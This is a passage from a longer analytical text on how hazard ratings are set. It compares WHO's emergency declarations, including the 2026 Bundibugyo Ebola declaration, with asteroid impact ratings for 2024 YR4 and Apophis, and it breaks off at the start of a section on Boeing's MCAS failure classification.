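One of the four Annex 2 questions is about restrictions on travel and trade, which may also be what a government fears most from reporting. These restrictions are part of K in the expected-cost rule. The reporting country bears most of K, while other countries bear much of the harm from a missed outbreak, so a government has a reason to delay reporting.

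Countries have reason to fear losing trade and travel when they report an outbreak. After India reported plague in 1994, it lost close to $2 billion in trade and tourism, by common estimates. During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, nearly a quarter of WHO's member states imposed travel bans or other measures that WHO had not called for, according to a 2015 independent review of WHO's response. In November 2021, South African scientists announced the Omicron variant of COVID-19, and Britain stopped flights from South Africa within a day or so. The South African government complained that other countries were punishing it for its skill in detecting new variants.

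It is harder to show that such costs change what governments report, because a concealed outbreak leaves few records. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) addressed this problem using meningitis reports to WHO from 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002. The cost of reporting rose in 1988, when a large outbreak linked to the pilgrimage to Mecca led to stricter vaccination requirements for pilgrims. The benefit rose after 1996, when a new international scheme began to supply vaccine to countries that reported outbreaks. The paper's regression compares each country with itself over time.

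Fewer countries reported meningitis after the pilgrimage rules came in, and the fall was largest among countries that had earlier reported relatively few cases. After the vaccine scheme began, reporting rose among countries that had previously reported none. Neither change is convincing alone, because vaccinating pilgrims may have prevented some cases and the 1996 epidemic may have caused others. Together they fit the view that governments consider what they stand to lose or gain by reporting, at least for outbreaks small enough to overlook. But the study measures whether countries reported at all, not how long they waited, and its data end before the modern Regulations.

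In *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection*, Chan, Brewer and colleagues (2010) measured delays in outbreak reporting. Using all of WHO's public outbreak notices from 1996 to 2009, they compared each outbreak's estimated start with the dates when it was discovered and when the public heard about it. With each later year, the chance that an outbreak would be discovered at any given moment rose by about 7 per cent, and the chance that it would be publicly announced rose by about 6 per cent, so reporting got faster on average. The study cannot distinguish delays caused by fear of trade losses from delays caused by poor laboratories, because both make the recorded dates later.

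The Regulations keep early reports confidential to reduce the harm that reporting an outbreak can do to a country. WHO generally may not share a government's notification with other countries until there is a PHEIC, confirmed international spread, or evidence that the country cannot contain the disease. A health ministry can therefore ask for help without immediately setting off travel bans. But people in neighbouring countries may not hear of the outbreak, and confidentiality does little for a government that expects WHO to declare an emergency soon.

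### Six declarations compared

The dates of first report in this table are not perfectly comparable. The dates for the DRC in 2018 and 2026 are when the government publicly declared an outbreak. The COVID-19 date is when WHO's office in China picked up a notice from Wuhan's health authorities, and the other three are when a government notified WHO.

| Emergency | First official report | PHEIC declared | Days between | Cases at declaration | Committee's advice |
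|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 18 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 7 | about 25 confirmed | in favour, first meeting |
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 | 1,711 confirmed, probable or suspected | unanimously in favour, first meeting |
| Ebola, DRC | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 | about 2,500 confirmed or probable | in favour, fourth meeting |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 | about 7,800 confirmed | divided a week earlier, then in favour |
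| Mpox | 7 May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 77 | more than 16,000 | nine against, six in favour |
| Ebola, DRC and Uganda | 15 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 2 | 10 confirmed, 246 suspected | not yet convened |

The number of cases doesn't determine when the WHO declares an emergency. Some of the variation is reasonable. A new influenza virus can cross the world in weeks, whereas Ebola spreads through close contact with the sick and the dead, so 25 cases of influenza can be more alarming than several hundred of Ebola. The two slowest decisions are harder to explain by how the diseases spread, because officials discussed the downsides of a declaration both times.

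In West Africa, WHO did not convene a committee until August 2014, when more than 900 people had died. The Associated Press later obtained internal messages from June of that year in which senior WHO staff worried that declaring an emergency could anger the affected countries, damage their economies or interfere with the pilgrimage to Mecca. The messages show that officials at an outside body were considering the harm a declaration could do to the countries they were rating. They do not prove that these worries caused the delay, since WHO staff also misjudged how the epidemic would develop.

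The committee met three times about the outbreak in the DRC without recommending a declaration. By its third meeting, on 14 June 2019, the country had recorded about 2,000 cases and travellers had carried the virus into Uganda. WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2019) records that members discussed at length the "possible unintended consequences" of a declaration and its effect on the response. They accepted that the event was extraordinary and that the Ugandan cases counted as international spread. They still advised against a PHEIC, because formal recommendations would not improve the response already under way.

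Under the definition, the committee had to judge whether the event might need a coordinated international response, but it instead judged whether a declaration would help. The same statement included a call for the international community to step up its funding, which suggests that the outbreak did need a coordinated response. A committee may have good reason to fear that a declaration will do harm, but if it therefore says that the criteria are not met, people who see only the decision will think it judged the danger to be lower. The committee changed its advice in July, after the virus reached Goma, a large city on the Rwandan border.

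The COVID-19 committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020, when China had confirmed several hundred cases, and was divided on whether to advise declaring an emergency. A week later, China had 7,711 confirmed cases and other countries had recorded about 80 more, a few of them in people who had never been to China. The committee then advised a declaration. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, followed its advice both times.

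He did not do so for mpox, a viral disease that causes painful sores. The committee advised against a PHEIC in June 2022, when there were about 3,000 cases, and its members still disagreed on 21 July. Some opponents feared that a declaration would increase the stigma against gay and bisexual men, who accounted for most cases. Tedros declared an emergency on 23 July, the first time a Director-General had done so without the committee's support.

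For *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees and Public Health Emergency of International Concern Designations*, Mullen, Potter and colleagues (2020) read 66 committee statements about nine outbreaks and noted which of the three criteria each statement relied on and the wording it used. Committees often interpreted the criteria vaguely and inconsistently, and often failed to say which ones an outbreak had met. The study covers only published statements, so members may have reasoned more consistently in private. That possibility adds little to the rating's credibility, because outsiders cannot check unpublished reasoning.

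### The dispute over H1N1

The 2009 influenza declaration was one of the fastest, and critics called it a false alarm. After declaring the PHEIC in April, WHO announced a pandemic on 11 June under a separate six-phase scale based on how widely the virus had spread rather than how many people it killed. Some governments had signed contracts that obliged them to buy vaccine once WHO announced a pandemic. The pandemic was milder than officials had feared, and governments were left with large stocks of unused vaccine.

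In June 2010 the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that three scientists who had helped write WHO's 2004 guidance on pandemic influenza drugs had done paid work for companies that made the drugs. WHO had not disclosed this. It was also keeping the names of its Emergency Committee members secret, which it said was to protect them from outside pressure. That month the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights body, accused health authorities of wasting public money and causing unjustified fear. Critics also noticed that in May 2009 WHO had removed from its website a description of pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness".

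Critics alleged that the obligations attached to a rating had pushed it up, because drug companies stood to profit from a high level and some of WHO's advisers had worked for them.

In May 2011, a review committee of outside experts, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, then head of the American Institute of Medicine, reported that it had found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions. In its view, critics who inferred a hidden commercial motive were overlooking public health officials' wish to prevent deaths. But it criticised WHO for keeping the emergency committee's membership secret, managing conflicts of interest poorly, and failing to describe the severity of the pandemic clearly.

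WHO had convened the reviewers under the Regulations, so their verdict was not wholly independent. The better defence of the June 2009 decision is that anyone could have checked it against the published rules. The top phase required sustained spread in more than one region of the world, and by then 74 countries had confirmed nearly 30,000 cases. A committee with no links to industry would have had to declare the same phase. The charge of industry influence has more force against the 2004 drug guidance, which left more to the scientists' judgement, and against the scale itself, which gave a mild pandemic and a catastrophic one the same number.

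The pandemic was real. Laboratories had confirmed more than 18,000 deaths by August 2010, and Dawood and colleagues estimated in 2012 that the virus had killed about 284,000 people in its first year. WHO now publishes the names of committee members and the interests they declare. Some commentators think the controversy also made WHO hesitate over Ebola in 2014. That is plausible, but we can't separate this effect from the other causes of delay with only one organisation and two outbreaks. Studies of withdrawn volcano and tornado warnings are a better test of whether false alarms reduce a rater's credibility.

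### The Ebola declaration of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 health authorities in the DRC received an alert about a fast-spreading illness with an unusually high death rate in Mongbwalu, a district of Ituri province in the north-east. According to the ICIR's *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in DRC, Uganda global emergency* (2026), a Nigerian news report based on WHO's notice, the national laboratory in Kinshasa found Bundibugyo virus in eight of 13 blood samples on 15 May, a day after they were collected, and the government declared an outbreak that same day. Bundibugyo is a rare species of the virus that causes Ebola disease, and no vaccine or drug was approved for use against it.

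Uganda then confirmed two cases in its capital, Kampala, on 15 and 16 May. Both patients had travelled from the DRC, and they had no apparent link to each other. Early on Sunday 17 May, Geneva time, Tedros declared a PHEIC. (WHO Regional Office for Africa (2026) dates the decision to 16 May.)

WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives the reasons. The DRC had eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, with at least four health workers among the dead. WHO treated the small number of confirmed cases as a sign of limited surveillance. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, and two unconnected travellers had fallen ill in Kampala within a day of each other, so many more people were probably infected than the laboratory had found. Fighting, crowded mining towns and the absence of a vaccine made delay likely to do more harm. The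 Kampala cases met the criterion of international spread, and WHO argued that measuring and controlling the outbreak would require international coordination. It also determined that the event was not a pandemic emergency.

The original statement included a confirmed case in Kinshasa, but a second test on that patient came back negative. WHO replaced the sentence the same day and added a note quoting both versions, so anyone can see what changed. The correction did not affect the decision because none of the three criteria depended on that patient.

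Tedros told journalists on 20 May that it was the first time a Director-General had declared a PHEIC before convening an Emergency Committee, according to WHO's transcript (2026). Health Policy Watch, a Geneva news service, also reported it as a first. Tedros said he had consulted both countries' health ministers and that the situation called for urgent action.

The legal basis for the declaration is sound but open to a technical objection. Tedros relied on the second paragraph of Article 12, under which a Director-General who agrees with the affected countries that there is an emergency then asks the committee for its views on recommendations. However, the fourth paragraph lists the committee's advice among the things the Director-General must consider when deciding whether there is an emergency, and on 17 May the committee had not yet given any. In the declaration, Tedros cited the countries'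 information, the scientific evidence and the assessment of risk, but not the committee. The more practical reading is that the Director-General must weigh whatever advice exists at the time, though a strict lawyer might say Tedros missed a step. The 2024 amendments barely changed the second paragraph, so earlier Directors-General could have taken the same route.

The committee met on 19 May, under the South African infectious disease specialist Lucille Blumberg, and agreed with both of his decisions. By the next day the DRC had 51 confirmed cases, almost 600 suspected cases and 139 suspected deaths. In June 2019, by contrast, a committee had declined to declare an emergency over an outbreak that had reached some 2,000 cases and spread to the same neighbour. The difference is partly justified, because in 2019 health workers had an effective vaccine against the species of Ebola virus involved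 and a large response was already running. But the third criterion was also interpreted differently, since in 2026 nobody asked for proof that a declaration would improve the response.

Most of the delay came before WHO had a laboratory result, after which it acted quickly. Nine days passed between the first alert and the collection of the samples that identified the virus, and Tedros said the virus had been circulating for some time before anyone detected the outbreak. The delay may have been due to the difficulty of recognising the disease, which begins with fever and headache, as malaria does. WHO also warned in its recommendations that GeneXpert, a widely used rapid testing machine, cannot detect Bundibugyo virus, so a negative result from one would not have ruled it out. WHO's account gives no sign that either government hid the outbreak, and the DRC announced its result on the day it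 arrived.

WHO published those recommendations on 22 May in *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). It asked the DRC and Uganda to screen departing travellers and to stop patients and their contacts from travelling abroad. It asked other countries to prepare for cases, but did not recommend that they suspend flights or refuse entry to people from the two countries. WHO had been blunter in its declaration, calling border closures a product of fear with "no basis in science" and warning that they push travellers towards unmonitored crossings.

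WHO publishes a graded risk assessment alongside the all-or-nothing PHEIC. On 22 May it rated the risk very high for the DRC, high for Uganda and the surrounding region, and low for the rest of the world. The graded assessment is probably more helpful to an ordinary reader, because someone in Brazil who heard only that WHO had declared an international emergency could not have known that WHO considered the risk there low.

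By 26 August the epidemic had grown to 5,815 confirmed cases and 2,788 deaths, nearly all in the DRC, with 20 cases in Uganda and one in France (WHO outbreak notice, 2026). It was the largest Ebola outbreak the DRC had recorded, and *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026), from ESCMID, a European society of infection specialists, ranked it second in the world by confirmed cases. The committee met again on 18 August, and Tedros kept the PHEIC in place without raising it to a pandemic emergency (WHO, *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026). According to WHO's summary of that meeting, the committee described the epidemic's growth as "of grave concern" and commended Uganda, which had found no new case since 16 July.

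WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports that the DRC had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths across eight provinces by 17 November. Kenya and Nigeria had also had cases, and both had begun the 42-day count that ends an outbreak if no new case appears. The committee met for a third time on 17 November, and Tedros extended the emergency again the next day. On 27 November, WHO (2026) issued updated recommendations calling for better security and faster research, and the PHEIC was still in force at the start of December.

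These figures don't show that the early declaration failed, because nobody knows how the epidemic would have gone without it. Uganda and the DRC came under the same declaration on the same day. Uganda stopped the virus after 20 cases and two deaths, and its outbreak was officially over on 27 August. In the DRC, armed conflict kept health teams out of many of the places where people were dying. An early rating can bring money and attention sooner, but it cannot get contact tracers into areas blocked by fighting.

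### What WHO needs from governments

A PHEIC is more independent than Japan's rating of Fukushima, because WHO is not responsible for the outbreak and loses no trade by declaring an emergency. But of the five roles set out earlier, WHO fully holds only one, setting the level. Governments hold most of the evidence. The eight positive samples in May 2026 came from a Congolese state laboratory, and WHO had no results of its own to compare with them. WHO also searches for outbreaks independently. Between 18 May and 28 August it picked up 76 possible signs of Ebola in 23 countries and territories and passed them to national authorities to help with checking. Investigation and laboratory tests ruled out 70 and confirmed six. A government that preferred not to find a case could weaken this system by failing to check properly.

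In January 2020, while evidence about COVID-19 was reaching the WHO slowly, Tedros publicly praised China for its openness. In recordings of internal meetings from the same weeks, which the Associated Press obtained and reported on that June, WHO officials complained that China was not giving them enough data to assess the spread of the virus. Chinese state laboratories had also decoded the virus's genome more than a week before China released it. WHO officials praised China publicly partly to keep information coming. For the same reason, the 2026 declaration's thanks to the DRC and Uganda for their "frankness" are weak evidence that the two governments were frank, although the dates suggest they were.

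Governments also supply the money. Tedros had released $3.9 million from WHO's emergency fund by 20 May 2026, a tiny sum for an epidemic across a war zone, and anything larger had to come from donors. The United States, for decades WHO's biggest funder, had announced in January 2025 that it would leave the organisation. In 2019 the committee said it was "deeply disappointed" by the shortage of funds for the DRC, in the same statement that advised against declaring an emergency. This dependence could bias WHO in either direction. It might declare early to attract donations, or wait to avoid offending the governments that elect the Director-General and pay its dues. The timing of the six declarations fits neither motive consistently.

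WHO also needs a government's permission to send teams into the country, and its agreement to use the quickest form of declaration. In May 2026 WHO consulted both health ministers, and the decision took two days. If either government had objected, the Regulations would have allowed up to 48 hours for talks and then required a committee procedure before Tedros could decide.

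## How three centres rate an asteroid

In 1998 astronomers depended on one office for position measurements of asteroids, much as WHO depends on governments for evidence about outbreaks. The office, the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts, collects these measurements from observatories around the world. On 11 March that year its director, Brian Marsden, announced that a mile-wide asteroid, 1997 XF11, was "virtually certain" to pass closer than the Moon in 2028 and had a small chance of hitting the Earth. The announcement made headlines worldwide the next day.

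*The Asteroid Impact Scare of Mid-March 1998* (Chapman, 1998) explains that nobody else could check the claim at first because Marsden had kept new measurements to himself for a month. He hadn't shown his result to colleagues at other institutions either. Within hours they persuaded him to release the data, and within hours of its release, astronomers in Pasadena and Helsinki had calculated that the chance of an impact was practically zero. Marsden refused to issue a correction that evening, but he withdrew the warning late the next day, after astronomers found images of the asteroid from 1990. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in Pasadena had meanwhile announced its result separately. "It sounded like we didn't have our act together," the Harvard-Smithsonian astronomer Daniel Green said in *Asteroid Far-Miss Moves Astronomers to Rethink System*, a report from the American science writers'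 association NASW.

In *1997 XF11*, Marsden (1999) argued that astronomers had neglected the asteroid until his announcement led them to the 1990 images. He accepted that a collision in 2028 would have needed highly unusual circumstances, but calculated that the March 1998 data allowed an impact in a later year, such as 2040, with a probability of up to about 1 in 100,000. Chapman put the chance of an undiscovered asteroid of that size striking before 2028 at 1 in 10,000, so even on Marsden's figures, 1997 XF11 was a much smaller danger than the asteroids nobody had found. Marsden's argument about publicity is stronger, because an alarm does bring in observations. Chapman notes, however, that Marsden could have telephoned the people likely to hold old images.

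By May 1998 astronomers had new reporting guidelines, and most of them told the Los Angeles Times (1998) they would try to follow them. Paul Chodas, one of the JPL astronomers who had corrected Marsden, said in JPL's *Twenty Years of Tracking Near-Earth Objects* that the affair showed "the importance of peer review before public statements like these are made". NASA created an office for near-Earth objects the same year, according to NDTV's *An Asteroid Was Streaking Towards Earth*, and an Italian service opened in 1999. Under an International Astronomical Union procedure, specialists now verify any calculation that shows a risk above a set level before they publish it.

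### From probability and size to a level

Richard Binzel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised the Torino scale, which is named after the 1999 conference in Turin where astronomers presented its revised form. A rater needs to know the probability that the asteroid will hit the Earth and the energy it would release, which depends on its size and speed. Live Science's *'Potentially hazardous' asteroid 2024 YR4 was Earth's first real-life planetary defense test* lists the scale's levels.

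| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | no hazard, because the object will miss or burn up in the atmosphere |
| 1 | normal for a new discovery, with a collision extremely unlikely |
| 2 | a fairly close pass that merits astronomers' attention, with a collision very unlikely |
| 3 | at least a 1% chance of a collision that would cause local destruction |
| 4 | at least a 1% chance of a collision that would devastate a region |
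| 5–7 | a credible threat of regional to global devastation |
| 8–10 | a certain collision, with local, regional or global effects |

A rising impact probability changes an asteroid's level only at certain thresholds. An asteroid 60 metres wide could destroy a city but not a region, so it goes to level 3 when the probability reaches 1 per cent and can't reach level 4. If a collision became certain, it would jump to level 8, as Binzel explained in Live Science's *'Just the tip of the iceberg'*.

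The time left before the encounter hardly affects the level. At level 3, officials and the public should pay attention if the encounter is less than ten years away. Specialists also use the Palermo scale, which takes fuller account of the time left and compares the danger with the background risk from all other asteroids. The Palermo value determines whether they must verify a calculation before publishing it.

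*2024 YR4* (2026), a paper on possible early images of that asteroid, counts only two objects above level 1 before 2024. 2004 VD17 spent three months at level 2 in 2006, and Apophis reached level 4 in December 2004, which is still the record.

### Shared observations, separate calculations

Three centres routinely calculate impact probabilities. NASA's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies (CNEOS) is at JPL in California. The European Space Agency (ESA) runs the Near-Earth Object Coordination Centre (NEOCC) in Frascati, near Rome. The third, the Near-Earth Objects Dynamic Site (NEODyS), is Italian. All three use the measurements that observers send to the Minor Planet Center, which now publishes them for anyone to use.

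Each centre fits an orbit to these measurements. Many slightly different orbits fit almost equally well, so the centre projects a large sample of them through the coming decades (NEODyS used 2,401 in 2004) and works out the probability that the asteroid is on an orbit that hits the Earth.

The results differ partly because the centres have to decide how much to trust each measurement. An observatory may have a slow clock or an outdated star catalogue, and some don't state their margin of error. A centre can give a doubtful measurement less weight or leave it out. *A practical re-weighting scheme of data fitting* (2026) tested a new way of weighting the observations of 2024 YR4, the asteroid that caused alarm in early 2025. The usual weights predicted later observations better than the new ones when using data up to 7 and 8 February 2025, but the choice made hardly any difference with data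 up to 20 February. The choice of weights therefore matters most early on, when an asteroid's hazard level is likely to be changing.

Apophis showed both the value and the limits of a second centre's check. On 20 December 2004 the Italian and American teams both found a chance of a few in 10,000 that the asteroid would hit the Earth in 2029. The measurements from its discovery in June fitted badly, so the teams distrusted them and held the result back while the observers remeasured their images. The corrected data put Apophis at level 2, and the two teams published together on 23 December, noting that the figures were bound to change.

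The odds of a 2029 impact rose from 1 in 300 on 23 December to 1 in 60 the next day and then to 1 in 37, according to Astronomy's *2004 MN4*, which uses the asteroid's original name. In a statement on MIT's *NEAR-EARTH ASTEROID 2004 MN4* page, the International Astronomical Union's working group accepted that the agreement between the two systems satisfied its review. The Spacewatch survey in Arizona then found images from the previous March, and by the early hours of 28 December the new data had ruled out the impact.

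A month later, radar showed that the March measurements were also wrong. They had put the 2029 pass about twice as far from the Earth as the radar did. The all-clear was still correct, and the radar data alone would have justified it. But the calculations had shown no sign of the fault, and two centres using the same faulty measurements could agree and both be wrong. Parallel calculation catches software errors and doubtful judgements, but astronomers need other telescopes or a different instrument to catch bad observations.

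### Three sets of figures for 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile found the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it passed the Earth. All three centres soon calculated a chance of about 0.05 per cent that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) gives most of the figures below. Borzych, a US Air Force colonel on a fellowship at NASA, reviewed the episode for the agency's planetary defence office.

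| Date | CNEOS | NEOCC | NEODyS | Torino level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | about 0.05% | slightly higher | slightly higher | 0 at CNEOS, 1 at the other two |
| 21 January 2025 | about 0.5% | 0.99% | 0.89% | 1 |
| 27 January 2025 | over 1% | over 1% | over 1% | 3 |
| 18 February 2025 | 3.1% | 2.8% | 2.3% | 3 |

The first estimates, in December, were within 20 per cent of each other but fell on either side of the boundary between levels 0 and 1. In January NEOCC's estimate was about twice that of CNEOS, yet all three centres gave level 1. Someone who saw only the levels would have thought the centres agreed more closely in January than in December.

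CNEOS raised its rating to level 1 on 29 December, after two more days of observations. That was about the last day the Goldstone radar in California could have measured the asteroid, perhaps precisely enough to keep it off level 1. An earlier rise probably wouldn't have helped, because the radar team didn't routinely watch the ratings and was away for the holidays. NASA has since tried out automatic alerts for asteroids that reach level 1.

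Having several centres also provides a backup. On 8 January, wildfires near Pasadena forced JPL to close its buildings and shut down its servers. Davide Farnocchia, a CNEOS orbit specialist, kept working from his home in Idaho, and the two European centres continued their calculations.

On 21 January CNEOS's figure was only about 0.5 per cent but rising, while the two European centres were already close to 1 per cent. At technical meetings on 22 and 23 January, the three centres compared the weights they gave to observations, the measurements they had rejected, and possible timing errors. They decided that small differences were acceptable but that 1 per cent "should be crossed at the same time", according to *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, the slides Farnocchia showed to other specialists on 4 February. All three passed 1 per cent on 27 January and made their results official.

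The asteroid's size could also have changed the level. Borzych gives 50 metres as the minimum for level 3, but in January astronomers knew only that 2024 YR4 was between 40 and 90 metres wide. The centres used a middle estimate. In March the James Webb Space Telescope measured the width as 60 metres, give or take 7, which supports their choice.

### Why the probability rose and then collapsed

The asteroid's possible positions on 22 December 2032 can be pictured as a line in space. In a simplified example, the line is 1.3 million kilometres long, every point on it is equally likely, and the Earth, about 13,000 kilometres across, lies somewhere along it. The chance of a collision is then 1 per cent. If better measurements shorten the line to 420,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1 per cent. If further measurements shorten it to 100,000 kilometres and the Earth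 is no longer on it, the chance drops to zero. The asteroid's path stays the same throughout. The real calculation has to allow for some positions being more likely than others, but the pattern is the same.

Most new asteroids never show this rise, because the Earth is soon no longer on the line. *Should you be worried about Asteroid 2024 YR4?* (Howells, 2025) quotes Bruce Betts, chief scientist of the Planetary Society, an American space advocacy group, who warned in January that the odds often go up before they fall to zero. An asteroid that reaches level 3 has usually had such a rise.

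The full Moon made the sky too bright to observe the asteroid between 9 and 15 February. During the gap, the asteroid faded until only larger telescopes could provide useful measurements, according to *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026). CNEOS calculated its peak impact probability of 3.1 per cent on 18 February using one new position from each of two telescopes. The next day, observations from the Very Large Telescope in Chile halved ESA's figure, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025). By 20 February NASA had lowered its estimate to 0.28 per cent, which put the asteroid at level 1. It was at level 0 by 25 February, when ESA gave the chance as 0.001 per cent.

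As with other downgrades, the fall to level 0 doesn't show that level 3 was a mistake. The centres couldn't have lowered the figure in advance just because they expected it to fall, since a 3.1 per cent chance of a hit already accounts for the 96.9 per cent chance of a miss. They did prepare people for the change. Binzel pointed out that, according to the scale's own description of level 3, further observations will probably lead to level 0. In its January notice, the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which NASA coordinates, put the chance of a safe pass at almost 99 per cent. Studies of withdrawn volcano and tornado warnings are a better test than a single asteroid of whether a downgrade still reduces trust in the rater.

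Impacts are too rare for anyone to check these probabilities directly against outcomes, but Farnocchia's slides suggest a rough check. Asteroids of this size hit the Earth about once in 5,000 years, so if the probabilities are accurate, one should reach a 1 per cent chance of impact about once in 50 years. There has been one such alarm since the scale began, which is consistent with that rate but only weak evidence for it. If alarms became much more frequent than this over many decades, the centres would probably be overstating the danger.

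### What the agreement cost

When three raters reach the same result without consulting each other, each one adds evidence. All three centres were over 1 per cent on the same day after the meetings of 22 and 23 January, but this was weaker confirmation than it looked because they had agreed beforehand that it should happen. Farnocchia reports "substantial progress toward more consistent results" on 23 January, so comparing results did affect the figures. If the centres had agreed to trust a bad measurement, all three would have made the same error.

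Borzych writes that the three institutions checked each other's data and reasoning "while maintaining independent methods and computations". The February figures support this, since the gap between 2.3 and 3.1 per cent is too wide for centres that had simply adopted a common number. CNEOS had the lowest figure in January and the highest in February, so no centre looks habitually cautious or alarmist, though two dates are too few to be sure. The Japanese space agency ran its own calculations with different software and got similar, slightly lower results throughout. The agreement probably reduced the independence of the inputs more than that of the methods.

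Waiting for agreement may also have delayed ESA's rating. On 21 January, NEOCC's estimate was only a hundredth of a percentage point below the 1 per cent threshold. If the estimate passed 1 per cent soon afterwards, ESA's level 3 came up to six days late. That hardly mattered for an impact almost eight years away, and observatories were already following the asteroid. But it was fading, and by the time of the international notice on 29 January only larger telescopes could contribute observations. Waiting would be much harder to defend for a hazard that developed faster, or one that observers could lose sight of within days.

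In return, the centres avoided issuing conflicting ratings. Without the agreement, ESA might have announced that the asteroid merited officials' attention while NASA, using the same observations, still rated it as normal. Governments could have received a formal warning based on one centre's figure while another centre told them the threshold was still some way off. The centres had good reason to avoid this after the conflicting announcements of 1998.

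The single level 3 rating did not show outsiders that the experts had differed by a factor of two, or what had changed since. The centres could have kept more of the independence by publishing a dated record of each centre's figure from before the meetings alongside the reconciled figures.

### Notices, restraint and publicity

The warning network must notify the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs and a planning group of space agencies when the centres' figures put the impact probability of an object wider than 10 metres above 1 per cent. The Torino level doesn't affect this duty, so a 20-metre asteroid with a 2 per cent chance of impact would trigger a warning even though it would rate below level 3. An asteroid of about that size exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013, damaging more than 7,200 buildings and injuring over 1,500 people.

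NASA must separately notify its own leaders and other American agencies. Kelly Fast, then NASA's acting planetary defence officer, sent those notices on the evening of 28 January. The network issued the international notice on 29 January, its first outside an exercise, and the UN office passed it to member states the next day. The network must also report when the probability falls back below 1 per cent, so a downgrade is a normal step under the rules. IAWN (2025) put the probability at 1 in 26,000 in its closing notice.

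These duties cost very little, so K in the expected-cost rule was close to zero for all three centres, which had no evacuation or shutdown to pay for. The expensive step would have been planning a space mission. This is recommended when a possible impact is within 50 years, its probability is above 1 per cent and the object is more than 50 metres wide. 2024 YR4 seemed to meet all three criteria by late January. On 5 February the space agencies' group decided that it was too early for specific mission plans and that it would wait for observations up to April or May. It could wait because the threshold is only guidance. If level 3 had automatically committed agencies to paying for a spacecraft, the centres would have come under much more pressure over whether the probability was 0.99 or 1 per cent.

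NASA made few public statements early on, to avoid dramatising an impact that would probably not happen. On 29 January it published a blog post, and one of its officials asked some outside organisations to keep their messages in line with NASA's. He thought it was too early to put maps of the possible impact zone online. An amateur published a fairly accurate one anyway. A newspaper then redrew it to include countries that were not in the original zone, and smaller papers copied the mistake.

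NASA's chain of command had to approve any explanation or summary the agency posted online about the asteroid. This could delay NASA's account of what level 3 meant, but the rating itself and the underlying data stayed public on the centres' websites. Borzych judges that efforts to keep a unified message delayed information by a few days at most. CNEOS has suggested that NASA approve basic facts in advance, such as the current probability and Torino level, so that staff can post them immediately.

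His verdict that public relations were generally a success deserves some caution, because NASA's planetary defence officers commissioned the review. He also records complaints that some organisations got too little credit for their early work because of "the need to control the narrative". He responds by pointing to 70 major articles that gave substantial credit to NASA, ESA, JPL and CNEOS, but this doesn't address the complaint of any other observatory that felt overlooked.

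Space agencies may also have a reason to rate too high. A threatening asteroid brings them publicity, and Live Science reports that astronomers got extra time on some of the world's most powerful telescopes because of the alarm. Borzych ends the review's list of lessons by arguing for more staff in the planetary defence office. In the expected-cost rule, such a benefit is a negative K. If A is 10 and M is 90, a K of −5 lowers the threshold for announcing from 0.10 to 0.05.

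Adding a second or third centre does not remove this bias, because NASA and ESA both gain from attention. Published thresholds and open observations are better protection. A centre that wanted a higher hazard level would have to skew its impact probability, and anyone with the right software could notice. In January, NASA had the lowest figure of the three centres and said little, which is also evidence against such bias. An agency seeking publicity would have done the opposite, although NASA also benefits from a reputation for restraint.

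### The unrated risk to the Moon

As the danger to the Earth disappeared, the chance that 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon on the same date rose. NASA put it at 1.7 per cent in late February 2025, and by June it had reached 4.3 per cent, higher than the chance of hitting the Earth had ever been. The possible lunar impact had no Torino level, because the scale covers only collisions with the Earth, and neither the warning network nor NASA's planetary defence office had instructions to monitor impacts on the Moon. Debris from a lunar impact could still have damaged satellites.

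Astronomers expected to wait until 2028 to observe the asteroid again, but a team found two short periods in February 2026 when the Webb telescope might be able to see it. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* reports that Webb did see the asteroid and that the observations ruled out a collision with the Moon. It will pass more than 20,000 kilometres away. NASA's and ESA's centres planned and analysed the observations together, as they had the year before.

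## How Boeing classified a failure of its own flight software

Assigning a high Torino level creates almost no extra work or expense for the asteroid centres, but an aircraft manufacturer that gives a possible failure in its own design a higher rating may need new hardware, extra tests and more pilot training. Boeing rated the unintended activation of MCAS, flight-control software on its 737 MAX airliner, as "major", the second-lowest of four categories. Unintended activations were later central to two crashes, of Lion Air flight 610 off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019. All 346 people on board the two aircraft died.

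### Four categories of failure

Before the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an airliner's design, the manufacturer works out how each system could fail and what would happen to the aircraft. It then assigns each failure a category that determines how rare that failure has to be.

| Category | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Software standard |
|---|---|---|---|
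| minor | slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D (loosest of the four) |
| major | less control or redundancy, or noticeably more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| hazardous | a large loss of safety margin, or serious injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| catastrophic | loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | 1 in a billion | A (strictest) |

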